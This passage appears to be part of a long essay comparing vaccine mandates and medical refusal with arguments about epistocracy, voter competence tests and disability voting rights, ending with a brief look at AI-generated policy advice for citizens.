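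California provides better evidence. In 2016 it stopped letting parents refuse school vaccines for non-medical reasons. Sindiso Nyathi and colleagues (2019) compared it with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier figures had closely followed California's. Measles vaccination rose by about 3 percentage points more in California than in the comparison group. More than nine in ten children were already vaccinated, so the law reached a large share of the rest. Medical exemptions also rose by 0.4 points, probably because some parents found a sympathetic doctor. The PPIC's *School Vaccination Rates Vary across California* still credits the state's strong requirements with keeping rates high in most areas.

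During the COVID-19 pandemic, Canadian provinces began at different times to require proof of vaccination in places such as restaurants and gyms. Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues (2022) used the differences in timing to estimate the rules' effect on vaccination. After a province announced its rule, weekly first doses rose by more than 60%, and by the end of October 2021 the rules had raised coverage by up to 5 percentage points. Some of the additional people vaccinated might have had the vaccine later anyway.

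Compulsion can also provoke resistance. Jacobson's lawyer mentioned the 1904 riots over vaccination in Brazil. In an experiment by Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm (2016), volunteers made choices about two imaginary vaccines. When the first was compulsory, people who already disliked vaccination became angry, and their uptake of the second, voluntary vaccine was 39% lower. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024) compared American states that had COVID-19 vaccine mandates with states that had banned them. They found no effect on first vaccinations, but fewer people took boosters and flu vaccines in the states with mandates. Many of these mandates covered only certain workers, so any effect on a state's first vaccinations would be hard to detect. The two groups of states also differed in many other ways.

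Maine ended non-medical exemptions in 2021. Smith (2026), in *7K students have left Maine's public school system*, reports that schools have since removed 200 students and that thousands more have turned to homeschooling. Homeschooling also grew in other states during the pandemic, so the law is unlikely to explain all the departures. ROZALIO told the Strasbourg court that countries with harsher rules have lower vaccination rates. But low rates may have led to the harsher rules, because several European governments tightened their rules after rates had fallen. Germany, for example, now requires measles vaccination, with fines of up to €2,500, according to the BBC's *Czech vaccines*.

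Mandates for childhood vaccines probably raise coverage by a few percentage points where refusing had been easy. The evidence that they put people off other vaccines is weaker, but a government that depends on voluntary uptake of those vaccines should take it seriously.

### American mandates in late 2026

American states, not the federal government, decide which vaccines schoolchildren must have, and all fifty require some, according to KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026). Robinson's *The States Where Parents Can't Claim Religious Vaccine Exemptions* identifies five that generally bar religious exemptions (California, Connecticut, Maine, New York and West Virginia), though West Virginia's rule is in litigation. No state required a COVID-19 vaccine for any school grade in May 2026, according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Requirements for Childcare and School (K-12)*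 (2026).

On 3 December 2026 the Supreme Court rejected an emergency request from James Childs, a Maine father who wanted a religious exemption from state vaccine laws for his son (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026, *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*). Because this was an emergency request, the refusal does not finally settle whether states must offer such exemptions. Childs had filed it one day after the United States lost its measles elimination status. Measles killed 15 people in the country in 2026, Robinson reports.

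Most bills to loosen school vaccine mandates failed between August 2025 and July 2026. The Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026) counted 102 bills on vaccine requirements or exemptions in that period, of which 84 would have relaxed the rules. Only two of the 102 became law, both minor changes in New Hampshire. Florida officials had announced a plan to end every school mandate, but by April an effort to drop just four vaccines had stalled, according to the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026). Parents' support for mandates is one likely reason. In a poll cited in KFF's *A Look at Recent Changes to State Vaccine Requirements for School Children*, 81% of parents said that public schools should require measles and polio vaccines, with some exceptions.

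The federal government mainly gives advice. Its expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, recommends vaccines, and many state laws use its list to determine which vaccines insurers must cover, pharmacists may give and, sometimes, schools must require. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and appointed new ones, who later voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. A federal court temporarily halted an overhaul of the national schedule, according to PPIC. In August 2026 President Trump issued an executive order endorsing a shorter schedule for children, but New York left its school requirements unchanged, Lewis (2026) reported in *NY’s back-to-school vaccine requirements are airtight, at least for now*.

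Fourteen new laws in eleven states and Washington, D.C., reduced or ended reliance on the federal panel. Colorado's law refers instead to state health officials or the American Academy of Pediatrics, a private medical society. California kept the federal recommendations as they stood on 1 January 2025 and let its health department revise them. The panel's advice had legal force in these states only because legislators had written it into their statutes, and they removed it when they stopped trusting the panel.

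## From the patient's refusal to the citizen's vote

Few of the state legislators who stopped relying on the federal vaccine panel could have judged its evidence for themselves, and most of the voters who elected them know even less. A defender of epistocracy will ask why people with so little knowledge should have the final say on decisions that can kill other people. C had the final say on her dialysis although her doctors knew far more about kidneys, but her case supports giving voters the final say less than it seems to.

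### Three tenets and a fallacy

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) broke the argument for epistocracy into three tenets. The *truth tenet* is that political decisions can be judged by standards that don't depend on how the decisions were made. For example, a war can be unjust even if everyone voted for it. The *knowledge tenet* is that a fairly small number of people know those standards better than the rest. The *authority tenet* is that their better knowledge justifies giving them political authority over everyone else.

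Some democrats reject the truth tenet and say that only the fairness of the procedure matters. Estlund replies that tossing a coin is also fair, since it gives everyone the same chance of changing the result, namely none. Hardly anyone would let a coin choose between two tax bills, so people must expect voting to do better than chance, and "better" implies a standard. He also accepts the knowledge tenet. It requires only that some people judge political questions better than others, which differences in upbringing and education make very likely. People can still deserve equal respect without being equally wise. (Socrates avoided the case for rule by the wise by denying the knowledge tenet, according to Estlund's earlier essay *Making truth safe for democracy*.)

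Estlund rejects the authority tenet because he thinks it commits the expert/boss fallacy. He asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He says a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent, not her expertise.

Applbaum's weather forecaster is a counterexample to the idea that superior knowledge always brings a right to command. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) gives one closer to medicine, in which a nutritionist knows that a diet would be good for you but may not force you to follow it. C's case is a less clear counterexample, because her doctors knew more than she did only about her kidneys, not about whether her life was worth the treatment.

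The medical case therefore proves only that knowing better is not enough to give someone a right to command. Knowledge may still help to justify authority when combined with something else, such as a patient's inability to decide.

The medical case also does not show that a majority has a better claim to rule than the experts do. In an online debate with Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan said that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question about the boss than "because there are more of us" (*The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, Cato Unbound, 2006). He had a point, because majorities boss people around too. Estlund had already conceded this in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), where he said that his question was not rhetorical and that some people can answer it.

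Estlund's own answer is the *qualified acceptability requirement*, under which nobody may coerce others without a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view among those coerced. Crazy and vicious views do not qualify, so a racist cannot block a law just by objecting to racial equality. But many mistaken views do qualify, so even if the pope knows God's will, the state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund applies this to graduates and economists. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups would govern better, and he thinks this is enough to rule out giving them extra power, whether or not the doubt is correct.

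Reasonable people can doubt that majorities choose well, so the requirement might seem to rule out democracy too. Estlund replies that unequal voting needs an extra justification, because a citizen with half a vote is formally and permanently under the rule of those with a whole one, while someone who loses an equal vote may win the next. An epistocrat will answer that much better laws would be worth this inequality.

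### A vote is power over other people

C's refusal mainly settled what would happen to C. Suppose a town votes on whether to close its dialysis unit and spend the money on roads. A healthy man who votes for closure is helping to take treatment away from patients who voted to keep the unit open and from children who could not vote, rather than refusing treatment for himself.

A patient's refusal mostly affects the patient, while a vote affects other people. This may be why Mill could defend the harm principle and still want to give educated people extra votes.

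Brennan bases his case for epistocracy on the same difference. In an electorate of *n* people, each voter has 1/*n* of the power over everybody else. With 50 million voters this share is tiny, but he thinks any power over other people needs justification. He therefore puts Estlund's question to ordinary voters, asking who made each of them even a fraction of his boss.

Brennan also reverses Plato's comparison of the ruler to a doctor. He compares incompetent voters to a bad surgeon, and everyone who has to live under their decisions to the surgeon's patients. Unlike a patient, who may refuse a bad surgeon, the losing side in an election cannot refuse the government. On this version of the analogy, the right to refuse treatment, which protected C, is a reason against letting everyone vote.

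Brennan's *competence principle* holds that it is unjust to take people's lives, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, because of an incompetent decision. He illustrates it with a jury that convicts without listening to the evidence, and another that convicts a man for being a Muslim. Neither verdict should stand, even if the defendant is guilty. He also imagines a doctor whose witchdoctor adviser throws alphabet soup into burning fat and reads a prescription from the letters. Even if the letters spell the right drug, the doctor has wronged the patient by exposing him to the risk.

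Brennan derives his *anti-authority tenet* from the competence principle. He holds that if some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that justifies not giving them authority over others. He can agree with Estlund that expertise alone gives no one the right to command, and claim only that incompetent people should not have authority over others either.

This avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but if a quarter of adults lost the vote, the other three-quarters would still make laws for them, and an excluded citizen could ask those voters who made *them* boss. The jury comparison obscures this problem because a juror dismissed for bias is not bound by the verdict, whereas an excluded voter still has to pay the taxes that others choose. Brennan accepts Estlund's acceptability requirement and grants that restricted voting may be unjust too, but he argues that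 it is less unjust than universal suffrage and would probably produce better laws.

The competence principle may also be too demanding for Brennan's own proposal to restrict the vote. It requires people to make every high-stakes decision competently. Brennan says, for example, that a jury's careless verdict should not stand even if the same jury is usually careful. But a well-informed electorate can be careless too. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* objects that restricting the vote therefore cannot guarantee a competent decision, and argues that political parties should make the voter's job easier by being sound themselves. *Against Democracy Epistocracy* argues that Brennan's restricted electorate would suffer from the same injustices he finds in democracy.

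His best reply is that a better-informed electorate would make fewer incompetent decisions. That may be true, but the prediction needs evidence, and it is weaker than the claim that citizens have a right to competence in every decision.

Some democrats would answer Brennan more simply that one vote never changes anything and so gives nobody power over anyone. He replies that voters have a status even if no single vote decides the result. Anyone who denies this, he says, must also say that taking away people's votes would not disempower them, which few democrats would want to say.

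### Why the people are not one patient

A democrat might still object that ruling experts would treat the public as a bad doctor treats a patient. Estlund (2019) examined this objection in detail in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, a conference draft. He widened the idea of paternalism to cover interference that prevents a person's moral mistakes, as well as mistakes about her own good. The wider definition is necessary because a bad vote mostly hurts other people.

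He started from *weak anti-paternalism*, the view that preventing someone's mistake is not necessarily enough to justify interfering with her. The view makes an exception for a competence gap, which requires that the person choose badly enough to fall below some threshold of competence and that the interference prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. A toddler walking towards a pond meets both conditions, but a sensible woman does not meet them just because her brother is more sensible. The English test of capacity also has a threshold of this kind, since it does not depend on whether the doctors would choose better.

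Estlund asks whether a large enough competence gap could justify giving some citizens more political power than others. One objection treats the people as a single patient with a right to run its own life, so that experts who overrule an election are like doctors who force dialysis on C. He thinks this objection fails even if a nation can be a single agent. Such an agent might not matter morally apart from its members, and its self-government would not make any of them self-governing. Suppose 52% of voters ban a drug that the other 48% want. The nation may have decided for itself, but the minority has had to accept a decision made by others.

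A more promising approach starts from equality. Under *symmetrical subjection*, whatever legal power one person has over another, the other also has over them. Two neighbours with one vote each on the local speed limit have equal power over each other. If one of them gets a second vote, their subjection becomes asymmetrical, although both must still obey the limit. Subjection is also asymmetrical when a colonial official votes on laws that do not apply to him, even if he has only one vote.

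Estlund distinguishes this from equal influence over decisions. If a town votes on the name of a street, a woman with two votes has more influence than her neighbour, but she doesn't clearly have power over him, because the name doesn't force him to do anything.

He suggested that people may have a right against asymmetrical subjection. If they do, an epistocracy interferes with that right even where voting has never been equal, much as a law against a drug interferes with people's choices even if the drug was never legal. As with paternalism, the interference would not automatically be justified because experts would choose better.

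But Estlund concluded that this objection to epistocracy is weak. People have a strong claim against paternalism because they have a strong claim to run their own lives, but a vote is a share in running everybody's life, so the claim to keep it is much weaker. Democracies also already deny the vote to children, apparently because children would vote badly. Defenders of democracy therefore have to explain why the threshold of competence should not be much higher than it is.

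He did leave them a possible reply. When voters or their elected parliament ban a drug for people's own good, they override individual choices without giving any adult more legal power than another. Paternalism is therefore sometimes justified, but this does not show that asymmetrical subjection is ever justified. The right against asymmetrical subjection might have fewer exceptions than the right against paternalism, but he did not try to prove that it does.

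Towards the end of the paper, Estlund argues that other defences of political equality face the same challenge. Niko Kolodny defends democracy by objecting to social hierarchy, John Rawls gave equal basic liberties priority over other benefits, and Estlund relies on the acceptability requirement. All three have to explain why equality would be worth keeping if experts would make laws that were much more just.

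He saw two main replies for democrats, who can argue that equality matters more than better decisions, that democracy makes good enough decisions to reduce the experts' advantage, or both. Estlund doubts that the appeal to equality can succeed without a case that democracy makes good decisions. He also accepts that epistocracy might in principle be morally better if unequal power were the only way to prevent a worse injustice. On his view, the case for democracy depends partly on how well voters choose, whereas C had a right to refuse dialysis however well or badly she chose.

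### When a refusal has no effect

Most people have never consented to their government, so any authority it has must come from somewhere else. Estlund points out that consent can be void, as when someone gives it under threat, and he asks why a refusal can't be void too. Under his theory of *normative consent*, if it would be wrong for you to refuse to accept someone's authority, your refusal may have no effect. You would then have a duty to obey as if you had agreed.

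Estlund gives the example of a plane crash after which a flight attendant who is helping the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe refuses without good reason. If authority always required actual consent, this despicable refusal would free him from the duty to obey her, but Estlund thinks he still has that duty. Even if she sends him for bandages when he correctly thinks that finding water would be wiser, he should fetch the bandages because she is in charge, unless the stakes are especially high.

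A doctor might try to use this theory against a patient. Suppose a father of three small children refuses a simple, life-saving operation out of stubbornness, and is wrong to do so. If Joe's refusal is void, it is not obvious why the father's should count.

Estlund accepts that some wrongful refusals are still binding. It may be wrong to refuse to lend your car to a friend who has often lent you his, but he still has no right to take it. Someone may break a promise by always refusing sex to a partner, but the partner still has no right to touch them without consent. On the other hand, a flatmate who never lets anyone play music eventually loses his veto over the stereo. Estlund admits that he has no general test to separate these cases. But he notes that if refusals of sex or the car were void, other people could interfere with someone's body or property. Voiding Joe's refusal, by contrast,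 only gives him a duty to obey and does not by itself allow the flight attendant to force him.

By this reasoning, the father's refusal remains valid, because voiding it would let a surgeon operate on him without his consent. At most, he might have a duty under the theory to do as his doctor says, but she would have no right to enforce it.

A 1978 case supports this treatment of bodies. Broadview Press' *Bioethics in Context Case Studies* describes Robert McFall, who had a rare bone marrow disease and was likely to die without a transplant. His cousin David Shimp, the only suitable donor, refused, so McFall asked a Pennsylvania court to compel him. The judge thought the refusal morally indefensible but would not order the transplant. Shimp's choice was not self-regarding, since McFall's life depended on it, so the right to refuse medical procedures must rest partly on control over one's own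 body. This further weakens the comparison with voting, because a vote affects other people and a citizen's voting power can be reduced without touching her body.

Estlund argues that citizens would be wrong to refuse the authority of a democracy that does better than chance at making just laws, provided that no one with a qualified point of view could reject the claim that it does. Hall (2024) disagrees in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, arguing that people in an emergency have a duty to complete the urgent task and may need to follow someone's lead to do it, but need not accept that person's authority. He also argues that if normative consent did establish authority, it would favour whichever procedure dealt best with urgent moral problems. He thinks this procedure would exclude the clearly ignorant, and that no reasonable person could object to it.

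Hall's criticism is persuasive when Joe can plainly see that the flight attendant is wrong. It is less persuasive in smoke and confusion, when passengers who follow their own judgement will get in one another's way. Hall's alternative to democracy also runs into the problem that people can agree some voters are clearly ignorant and still disagree about how to identify them.

### Finding the right expert

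Viehoff rejects epistocracy by arguing that an expert's knowledge gives her authority over you only if obeying her makes up for your own unreliability. You must therefore be good enough at recognising experts for obedience to improve your decisions, which he calls the *identifiability condition*. His argument doesn't rely on equality or on what reasonable people could accept.

A made-up example shows how good you would have to be. Suppose a citizen judges political questions correctly 60% of the time and the true expert is right 90% of the time. The citizen picks the true expert with probability *p* and otherwise picks a false one, who is right with probability *f*. If she defers to whomever she picks, her chance of being right is:

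0.9*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Deferring helps if it makes her chance of being right more than 0.6. If false experts are never right, *f* is 0 and her chance is 0.9*p*, so *p* must exceed 2/3. If false experts are right 40% of the time, her chance is 0.4 + 0.5*p*, so *p* need only exceed 0.4.

Viehoff says that to gain from deferring, people must be more reliable at identifying the expert than at judging the question, and usually quite a bit more. This is correct if false experts are useless, since a citizen who judges the question correctly with probability 0.6 must then identify the expert with probability above 2/3. But the requirement is too strict if false experts are mediocre, because she can then gain from deferring even if she picks the wrong adviser more often than the right one.

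In the calculation, *f* is the false experts' accuracy on the questions the citizen brings to them. People often choose advisers who share their mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous will probably look for a doctor who agrees. In the worst case, the citizen picks the true expert only on the 60% of questions she would have got right anyway, and on the rest she picks a false expert who repeats her mistakes. She would then be right 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time, less often than if she had trusted herself.

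Patients have some protection against this because they can judge doctors without knowing much medicine. Viehoff compares this to buying shoes, where he can tell whether a pair fits without being able to make one. In the same way, two people with very different ideas about medicine can both see that one doctor's patients recover more often than another's.

Laws are harder to judge because they also settle how to weigh one good against another. An expert lawmaker would therefore need moral expertise, which you can check only by comparing the person's past moral judgements with your own considered views.

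Suppose a parliament is debating a bill to legalise assisted dying. Ruth thinks the law should never let one person help to end another's life, while Tom thinks adults should be free to choose when to die. Both know that their first reactions are often hasty, so each looks for an adviser whose past judgements have seemed right to them after long reflection. Ruth chooses a hospice chaplain and Tom chooses a retired judge. Each may make better decisions by their own standards, but the chaplain opposes the bill and the judge supports it. Even if Ruth should obey the chaplain and Tom should obey the judge, neither adviser has authority over both of them.

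Political authority must also meet what Viehoff calls the *convergence condition*, which requires most members of a community to have reason to obey the same expert. He thinks this is very unlikely in a society whose members disagree deeply about morals. People might agree more easily about general qualities such as freedom from bias, but many people are fairly unbiased, so this would not single out one ruler. Only someone who is already making moral judgements can recognise the moral qualities that might.

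People could instead obey a group without knowing why it deserves obedience, as a small child obeys her parents. A country might, for example, obey anyone who has passed a difficult examination in ethics. As long as the examination picked out wise people, citizens would benefit even if they thought of it only as a tradition. But power and money would attract candidates who had learned to pass without becoming wise. Citizens who had never known what the examination was for would be unlikely to notice, and the people in power would have little reason to tell them.

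Other philosophers are more open to authority based on expertise. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can justify political authority in principle, but that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political issues. Jeffrey defends rule by institutions with specialised knowledge, in fields such as public health and climate science, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*. Relying on specialised knowledge makes it easier for citizens to agree on who the experts are, since Ruth and Tom could accept the same virologist despite their moral differences.

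Jeffrey also suggests that agencies would work better if experts in the field assessed directors' qualifications, rather than presidents appointing whomever they liked. A similar rule for the federal vaccine panel might have stopped the health secretary from replacing all its members at once. But if the panel's recommendations were legally binding, it would face the same trade-offs as a chief scientist with emergency powers, and agreement about virology does not settle those. Jeffrey's partial solution is for expert bodies to give citizens several ways to comply, such as vaccination or regular testing, though the experts would still decide which options to offer.

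Viehoff argues that people's expertise does not give others a duty to obey them, but he does not object to putting experts in office. If citizens already have good reason to obey whoever runs the health ministry, they will be better off with a competent minister, even if most of them cannot tell how competent she is. They may therefore vote for candidates they think are knowledgeable. But he thinks that if the office gets its authority partly from an equal vote, protecting this equality may generally matter more than choosing a slightly better minister.

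His argument therefore does not refute Brennan, who can describe voting as a kind of office and ask for minimum qualifications without telling anyone to obey experts. Brennan would still need a way to recognise competent voters, and people with different moral views would have to be able to trust it.

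## Whether voters could be tested as patients are

Democracies already deny the vote to children, so Estlund asks what would be wrong with a much higher threshold of competence. Part of the answer is that an age limit isn't really a test, because children meet it by getting older, whereas an exam could exclude someone for life. Officials also need only a birth certificate to apply it. But it is crude, because many 16-year-olds know more about politics than their parents do. Icenogle and Steinberg found that calm reasoning reaches adult levels at about 16. Voters usually have weeks to make up their minds, so this finding suggests that most countries set the limit too high. Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007.

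This explains why an age limit is tolerable, but not why adults should face no test. If a child is barred from voting because she would not understand what she was doing, the same reason seems to apply to a man with advanced dementia.

### A capacity test for voting

Maine's constitution bars people "under guardianship for reasons of mental illness" from voting. Three women under guardianship, using the names Jane, Jill and June Doe, challenged the ban in the federal district court in Maine in *Doe v. Rowe* (2001). Jane and Jill, who both had bipolar disorder, had each asked a local judge for permission to vote in the November 2000 election. Jane's judge agreed, but Jill's refused because he thought the constitution required him to. Jill's psychiatrist believed she could vote, although she could not make responsible decisions about her psychiatric treatment. June told her psychiatrist that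 she would leave some ballot questions blank because she didn't know about those issues.

The federal court struck down the ban because nobody had warned the women that they could lose the vote by being placed under guardianship. The ban also did not fit its purpose, since Maine let people under guardianship for intellectual disability or senility vote without checking what they understood. Both sides accepted that the state could exclude people who do not understand the nature and effect of voting well enough to make an individual choice, a test that became known as the Doe standard. Maine's voters had refused to remove the ban from the constitution in 1997 and 2000 (Smith, 2023, *Maine Referendum Spotlights Voting Rights for People Under Guardianship*), and they refused again in November 2023.

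Paul Appelbaum, who helped to identify the four abilities that doctors look for in patients, turned the Doe standard into a short interview with two colleagues. In the Competence Assessment Tool for Voting (CAT-V), the interviewer asks someone to imagine that it is election day for state governor, then asks six questions:

1. What will people do to choose the next governor?
2. How will they decide who has won?
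3. Which of these two candidates would you vote for? (The interviewer first describes both.)
4. How is your candidate better than the other one?
5. How could your candidate's election affect your life?
6. Would you want to vote in the next election for governor, and why?

Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points. *Examining Voting Capacity in Older Adults with and without Cognitive Decline* (Poptsi, Moraitou and colleagues, 2022) gives examples for the second question. An answer that the person with the most votes wins gets 2 points, "By the numbers" gets 1, and an answer about the candidates' zodiac signs gets 0. Only the first three questions belong to the Doe standard, so the top Doe score is 6. The other questions test reasoning and appreciation.

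Appelbaum, Bonnie and Karlawish (2005), in *The Capacity to Vote of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease*, tried the interview on 33 patients and found that wanting to vote was a poor guide to having the capacity to vote. Patients with mild disease generally had that capacity, and most of those with severe disease did not. Patients with moderate disease varied so much that only an interview could show which of them had it.

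In *The Capacity to Vote of Persons With Serious Mental Illness* (2009), Raad, Karlawish and Appelbaum interviewed 52 outpatients in New York, most of whom had psychotic disorders. The Doe questions took about four minutes, and 92% of the patients scored at least 5 out of 6. Three could not choose a candidate, but they said they wanted more time or information, which is weak evidence of incapacity. Requiring good answers to the other three questions would have excluded some people who met the Doe standard and made the result depend more on who scored the interview. When a second person rescored ten of the interviews, the two scorers agreed on 90% of the Doe answers but only 60% of the answers to question 5 and 70% of those to question 6.

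There is no agreed pass mark, and a strict one would exclude some people with no mental illness. Marcus and Nel (2021), in *An assessment of voting knowledge and related decisions*, gave an adapted version of the interview to 60 South African psychiatric inpatients and 30 orthopaedic patients. Forty of the psychiatric patients and 22 of the orthopaedic patients scored at least 5 on the Doe questions, so a pass mark of 5 would have denied the vote to more than a quarter of the orthopaedic patients. Total scores depended on education, not on which hospital the patient was in, so Marcus and Nel advise against using the interview to screen voters.

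Poptsi and colleagues studied 391 older people in Greece and concluded that only people who score above 28 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a general test of memory and thinking, have the capacity to vote. That threshold would exclude many people with mild Alzheimer's disease whom Appelbaum and colleagues found able to vote. People would also be tested on things other than voting, such as today's date, and someone who has forgotten the date may still know which party she wants in government.

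### Disability and the right to vote

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people the same political rights as everyone else. In a 2013 case from Hungary, the committee that monitors the convention decided that even an individual assessment of a disabled person's ability to vote is discriminatory, since nobody else has to take one.

The European Court of Human Rights has been more permissive. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), it ruled against a law that automatically took the vote from everyone under partial guardianship. People under partial or full guardianship made up about 0.75% of Hungarian adults. The judges objected to treating people with mental disabilities as a single class and removing their votes without individual evaluation by a court.

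*Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark* followed in 2021. Martin Rosenlind worked on a reception desk and watched the television news every morning and evening. He had asked for a guardian because he had trouble managing money, and a Danish court removed his legal capacity so that he could not run up more debt. Under the Danish constitution, he therefore also lost his vote in national elections. The other applicant, Tomas Strøbye, said he had shared a single vote with his mother, who was his guardian and did not always share his politics.

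The European judges found no violation. Denmark's rule affected only 0.046% of adults, a court had examined each person's legal capacity, and parliament had gradually narrowed the exclusion. But no court had asked whether either man could *vote*, as a test of one decision at a time would require. The Danish rule goes back to 1849, when the lawmakers who wrote the constitution thought that a man who could not run his own finances should have no say in the nation's. (They excluded women too.)

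Gerard Quinn, the UN's expert on disability rights, and the UN committee called the ruling a major disappointment (Quinn, 2021). By then Denmark had changed its law so that courts could restrict some of a person's financial powers without taking away his vote. Both men regained the vote in 2019. Later European rulings depend on whether a court has assessed the individual. The judges accepted an exclusion after such an assessment in *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), but rejected an automatic one in *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* (2022). In the United States, federal law still allows exclusion for "mental incapacity", and most states have some restriction of this kind, according to the National Disability Rights Network's *Primer on Voting Rights of Individuals Subject to Guardianship* (2023).

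England has one of the most developed medical tests of capacity but no such test for voters. Parliament abolished the old common-law bar in 2006, and the Mental Capacity Act forbids anyone to vote on behalf of a person who lacks capacity. This makes sense, because a patient who fails a capacity test has a decision made in her best interests, which may save her life, whereas a voter who failed one would only lose her vote. Excluding her could only protect other people from her mistakes, and a group as small as Denmark's excluded group, about one adult in 2,200, can do very little harm. So little protection does not seem to justify the risk of wrongly excluding someone like Rosenlind.

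### From capacity to knowledge

That argument does not answer Brennan, who worries about tens of millions of ordinary voters. One of the systems he defends in *Against Democracy* (2016) would give the vote only to people who pass an exam in basic political knowledge, perhaps including some economics and political science. Someone could score full marks on the CAT-V and still fail this exam because she did not know which party controlled Congress.

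In *Medical vs. Democratic Consent*, the philosopher Zwolinski supports higher standards for voters by comparing them with patients. Patients must give informed consent, but voters need not even know who the other candidate is, even though political decisions can authorise deadly force. Zwolinski asks whether the standard for voters should be higher than the standard for patients.

But informed consent puts the main burden on doctors, who must explain the treatment first. JB did not have to know how surgeons amputate a leg before she came to the hospital. The closest political equivalent would be a duty on governments to send every voter clear information about the choices, rather than to test what voters already know. And if a patient's consent is invalid, the surgeon can usually leave her untreated, whereas somebody has to govern the country whoever is allowed to vote.

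What an exam would measure also matters. Suppose a woman in a steel town wants high tariffs on foreign steel. A capacity test checks whether she can tell the candidates apart and pick one. A knowledge test might check whether she knows the current tariff. A third kind of test would mark her down for disagreeing with most economists about whether tariffs make the country richer. Brennan seems to have something like this last standard in mind in *Judgments of Superiority*, an excerpt from his book. His five-year-old son might well fail a capacity test such as the CAT-V, but Brennan jokes that the boy is superior to the American public on many economic questions, because he has no opinion while the typical American is a mercantilist (roughly, someone who thinks a country gets rich by exporting more than it imports).

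In medicine, an unwise choice does not prove incapacity. Under that rule, wanting tariffs would not disqualify the woman from voting, since she may accept the economists' forecast and still care more about her town than about cheaper cars. Brennan can fairly reply that her vote, unlike a patient's refusal, could raise prices for everyone. That is a good reason not to apply the medical rule to voters without further argument. But if an exam marked her view wrong, the examiners would be settling a political dispute by excluding voters on one side of it.

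### Who sets the exam and who fails it

American states have a long history of testing voters. In *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), the US Supreme Court considered a law that required applicants to explain a passage of the constitution to the satisfaction of a local registrar. Registrars turned away highly educated Black applicants. According to evidence in the case, one registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as a white applicant's explanation of a clause on free speech. The court called the law "not a test but a trap". In Mississippi, which used a similar test, fewer than 7% of eligible Black adults were registered in 1964. About 60% were registered by 1967, two years after Congress suspended such tests there and sent federal officials to register voters.

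Brennan replies that officials ran those tests in bad faith, and that this does not make every exam unjust. A machine could mark a multiple-choice paper without knowing anyone's race. This would remove the registrar's discretion, but whoever wrote the questions would still have a lot of it. A governing party could ask about farm subsidies or about bus fares, depending on whose supporters it wanted to pass. Brennan suggests letting citizens decide democratically what counts as competence, since people can often describe a good voter without being one. Even if they can, politicians would still have to turn the description into questions, and their jobs would depend on who passed.

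Even a fairly run exam would produce unequal results. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter found in *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996) that white Americans, men and richer people did better on questions about politics. Brennan accepts that most poor Black women in the United States would currently fail even a mild exam. In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court refused to let a North Carolina county bring back its literacy test, even if the county ran it fairly, because the county had given Black children worse schools. Estlund argues that people can reasonably suspect a similar bias in any "educated" electorate, since the way its members are selected may skew who they are and so how well they judge.

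Brennan answers that unequal scores are a symptom of injustice, and that a country should cure the injustice. He also cites evidence that people vote for what they think is good for the nation, not for themselves, so those who passed would not simply neglect those who failed. But even well-meaning voters who have never depended on a night bus may not realise what cutting it would do to a hospital cleaner, and if the cleaner cannot vote, politicians have less reason to find out.

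He answers people who find the exam insulting by describing a shopper choking in a store. His brother-in-law David, a surgeon, offers to help, but a bystander with no training insists on tossing a coin for the right to do it. The bystander should obviously get over any insult and let David help. But everybody in the store agrees on what helping means, and David can prove that he is a surgeon. People who disagree about tariffs or abortion don't agree on who is qualified to help.

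The exam's defenders also need to show that people who know more vote better. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels studied six American presidential elections. He compared voters who were similar in traits such as age, race and income but differed in how much they knew, and used the differences to estimate how everyone would have voted if fully informed. He estimated that incumbent presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Knowledge seems to change enough votes to decide a close election, although Bartels could not rule out that the effect came from other differences between people who follow politics and people who don't.

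His results do not show that the informed votes were better. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) asked students to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students who knew most about politics were also the most biased, accepting arguments on their own side and criticizing the rest. A medical school can check its exams by seeing whether doctors with higher marks lose fewer patients, but nobody can check a voter exam this way without first deciding which election results were right.

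## Citizens and accurate policy advice from AI

An exam would keep uninformed people from voting, but AI might inform them instead. A voter who does not know how a tariff affects steel prices can now ask a system that forecasts about as well as professionals. Accurate advice would weaken Brennan's complaint that voters are ignorant. It would also revive Plato's argument for rule by experts, because a system that forecasts better than everybody might seem a better ruler than any human expert.

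### What policy advice can be accurate about

Suppose a city council is considering a £10 daily charge for driving into the centre, and an AI system compares three options (the figures are invented).

| Option | Early deaths prevented each year | Cost to 6,000 low-paid night workers who must drive |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0 | Nothing |
| Charge for everyone | 12 | £600 a year each |
| Charge with these workers exempt | 9 | Nothing |

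If the system also forecasts that 40,000 cars a day will enter the centre next June, somebody can count the cars and check the forecast. It is harder to check whether the charge would prevent twelve deaths, because that means comparing the city with the charge to the same city without it, and only one of them will exist. Researchers can compare the city with similar ones, but the answer will depend partly on which cities they pick.

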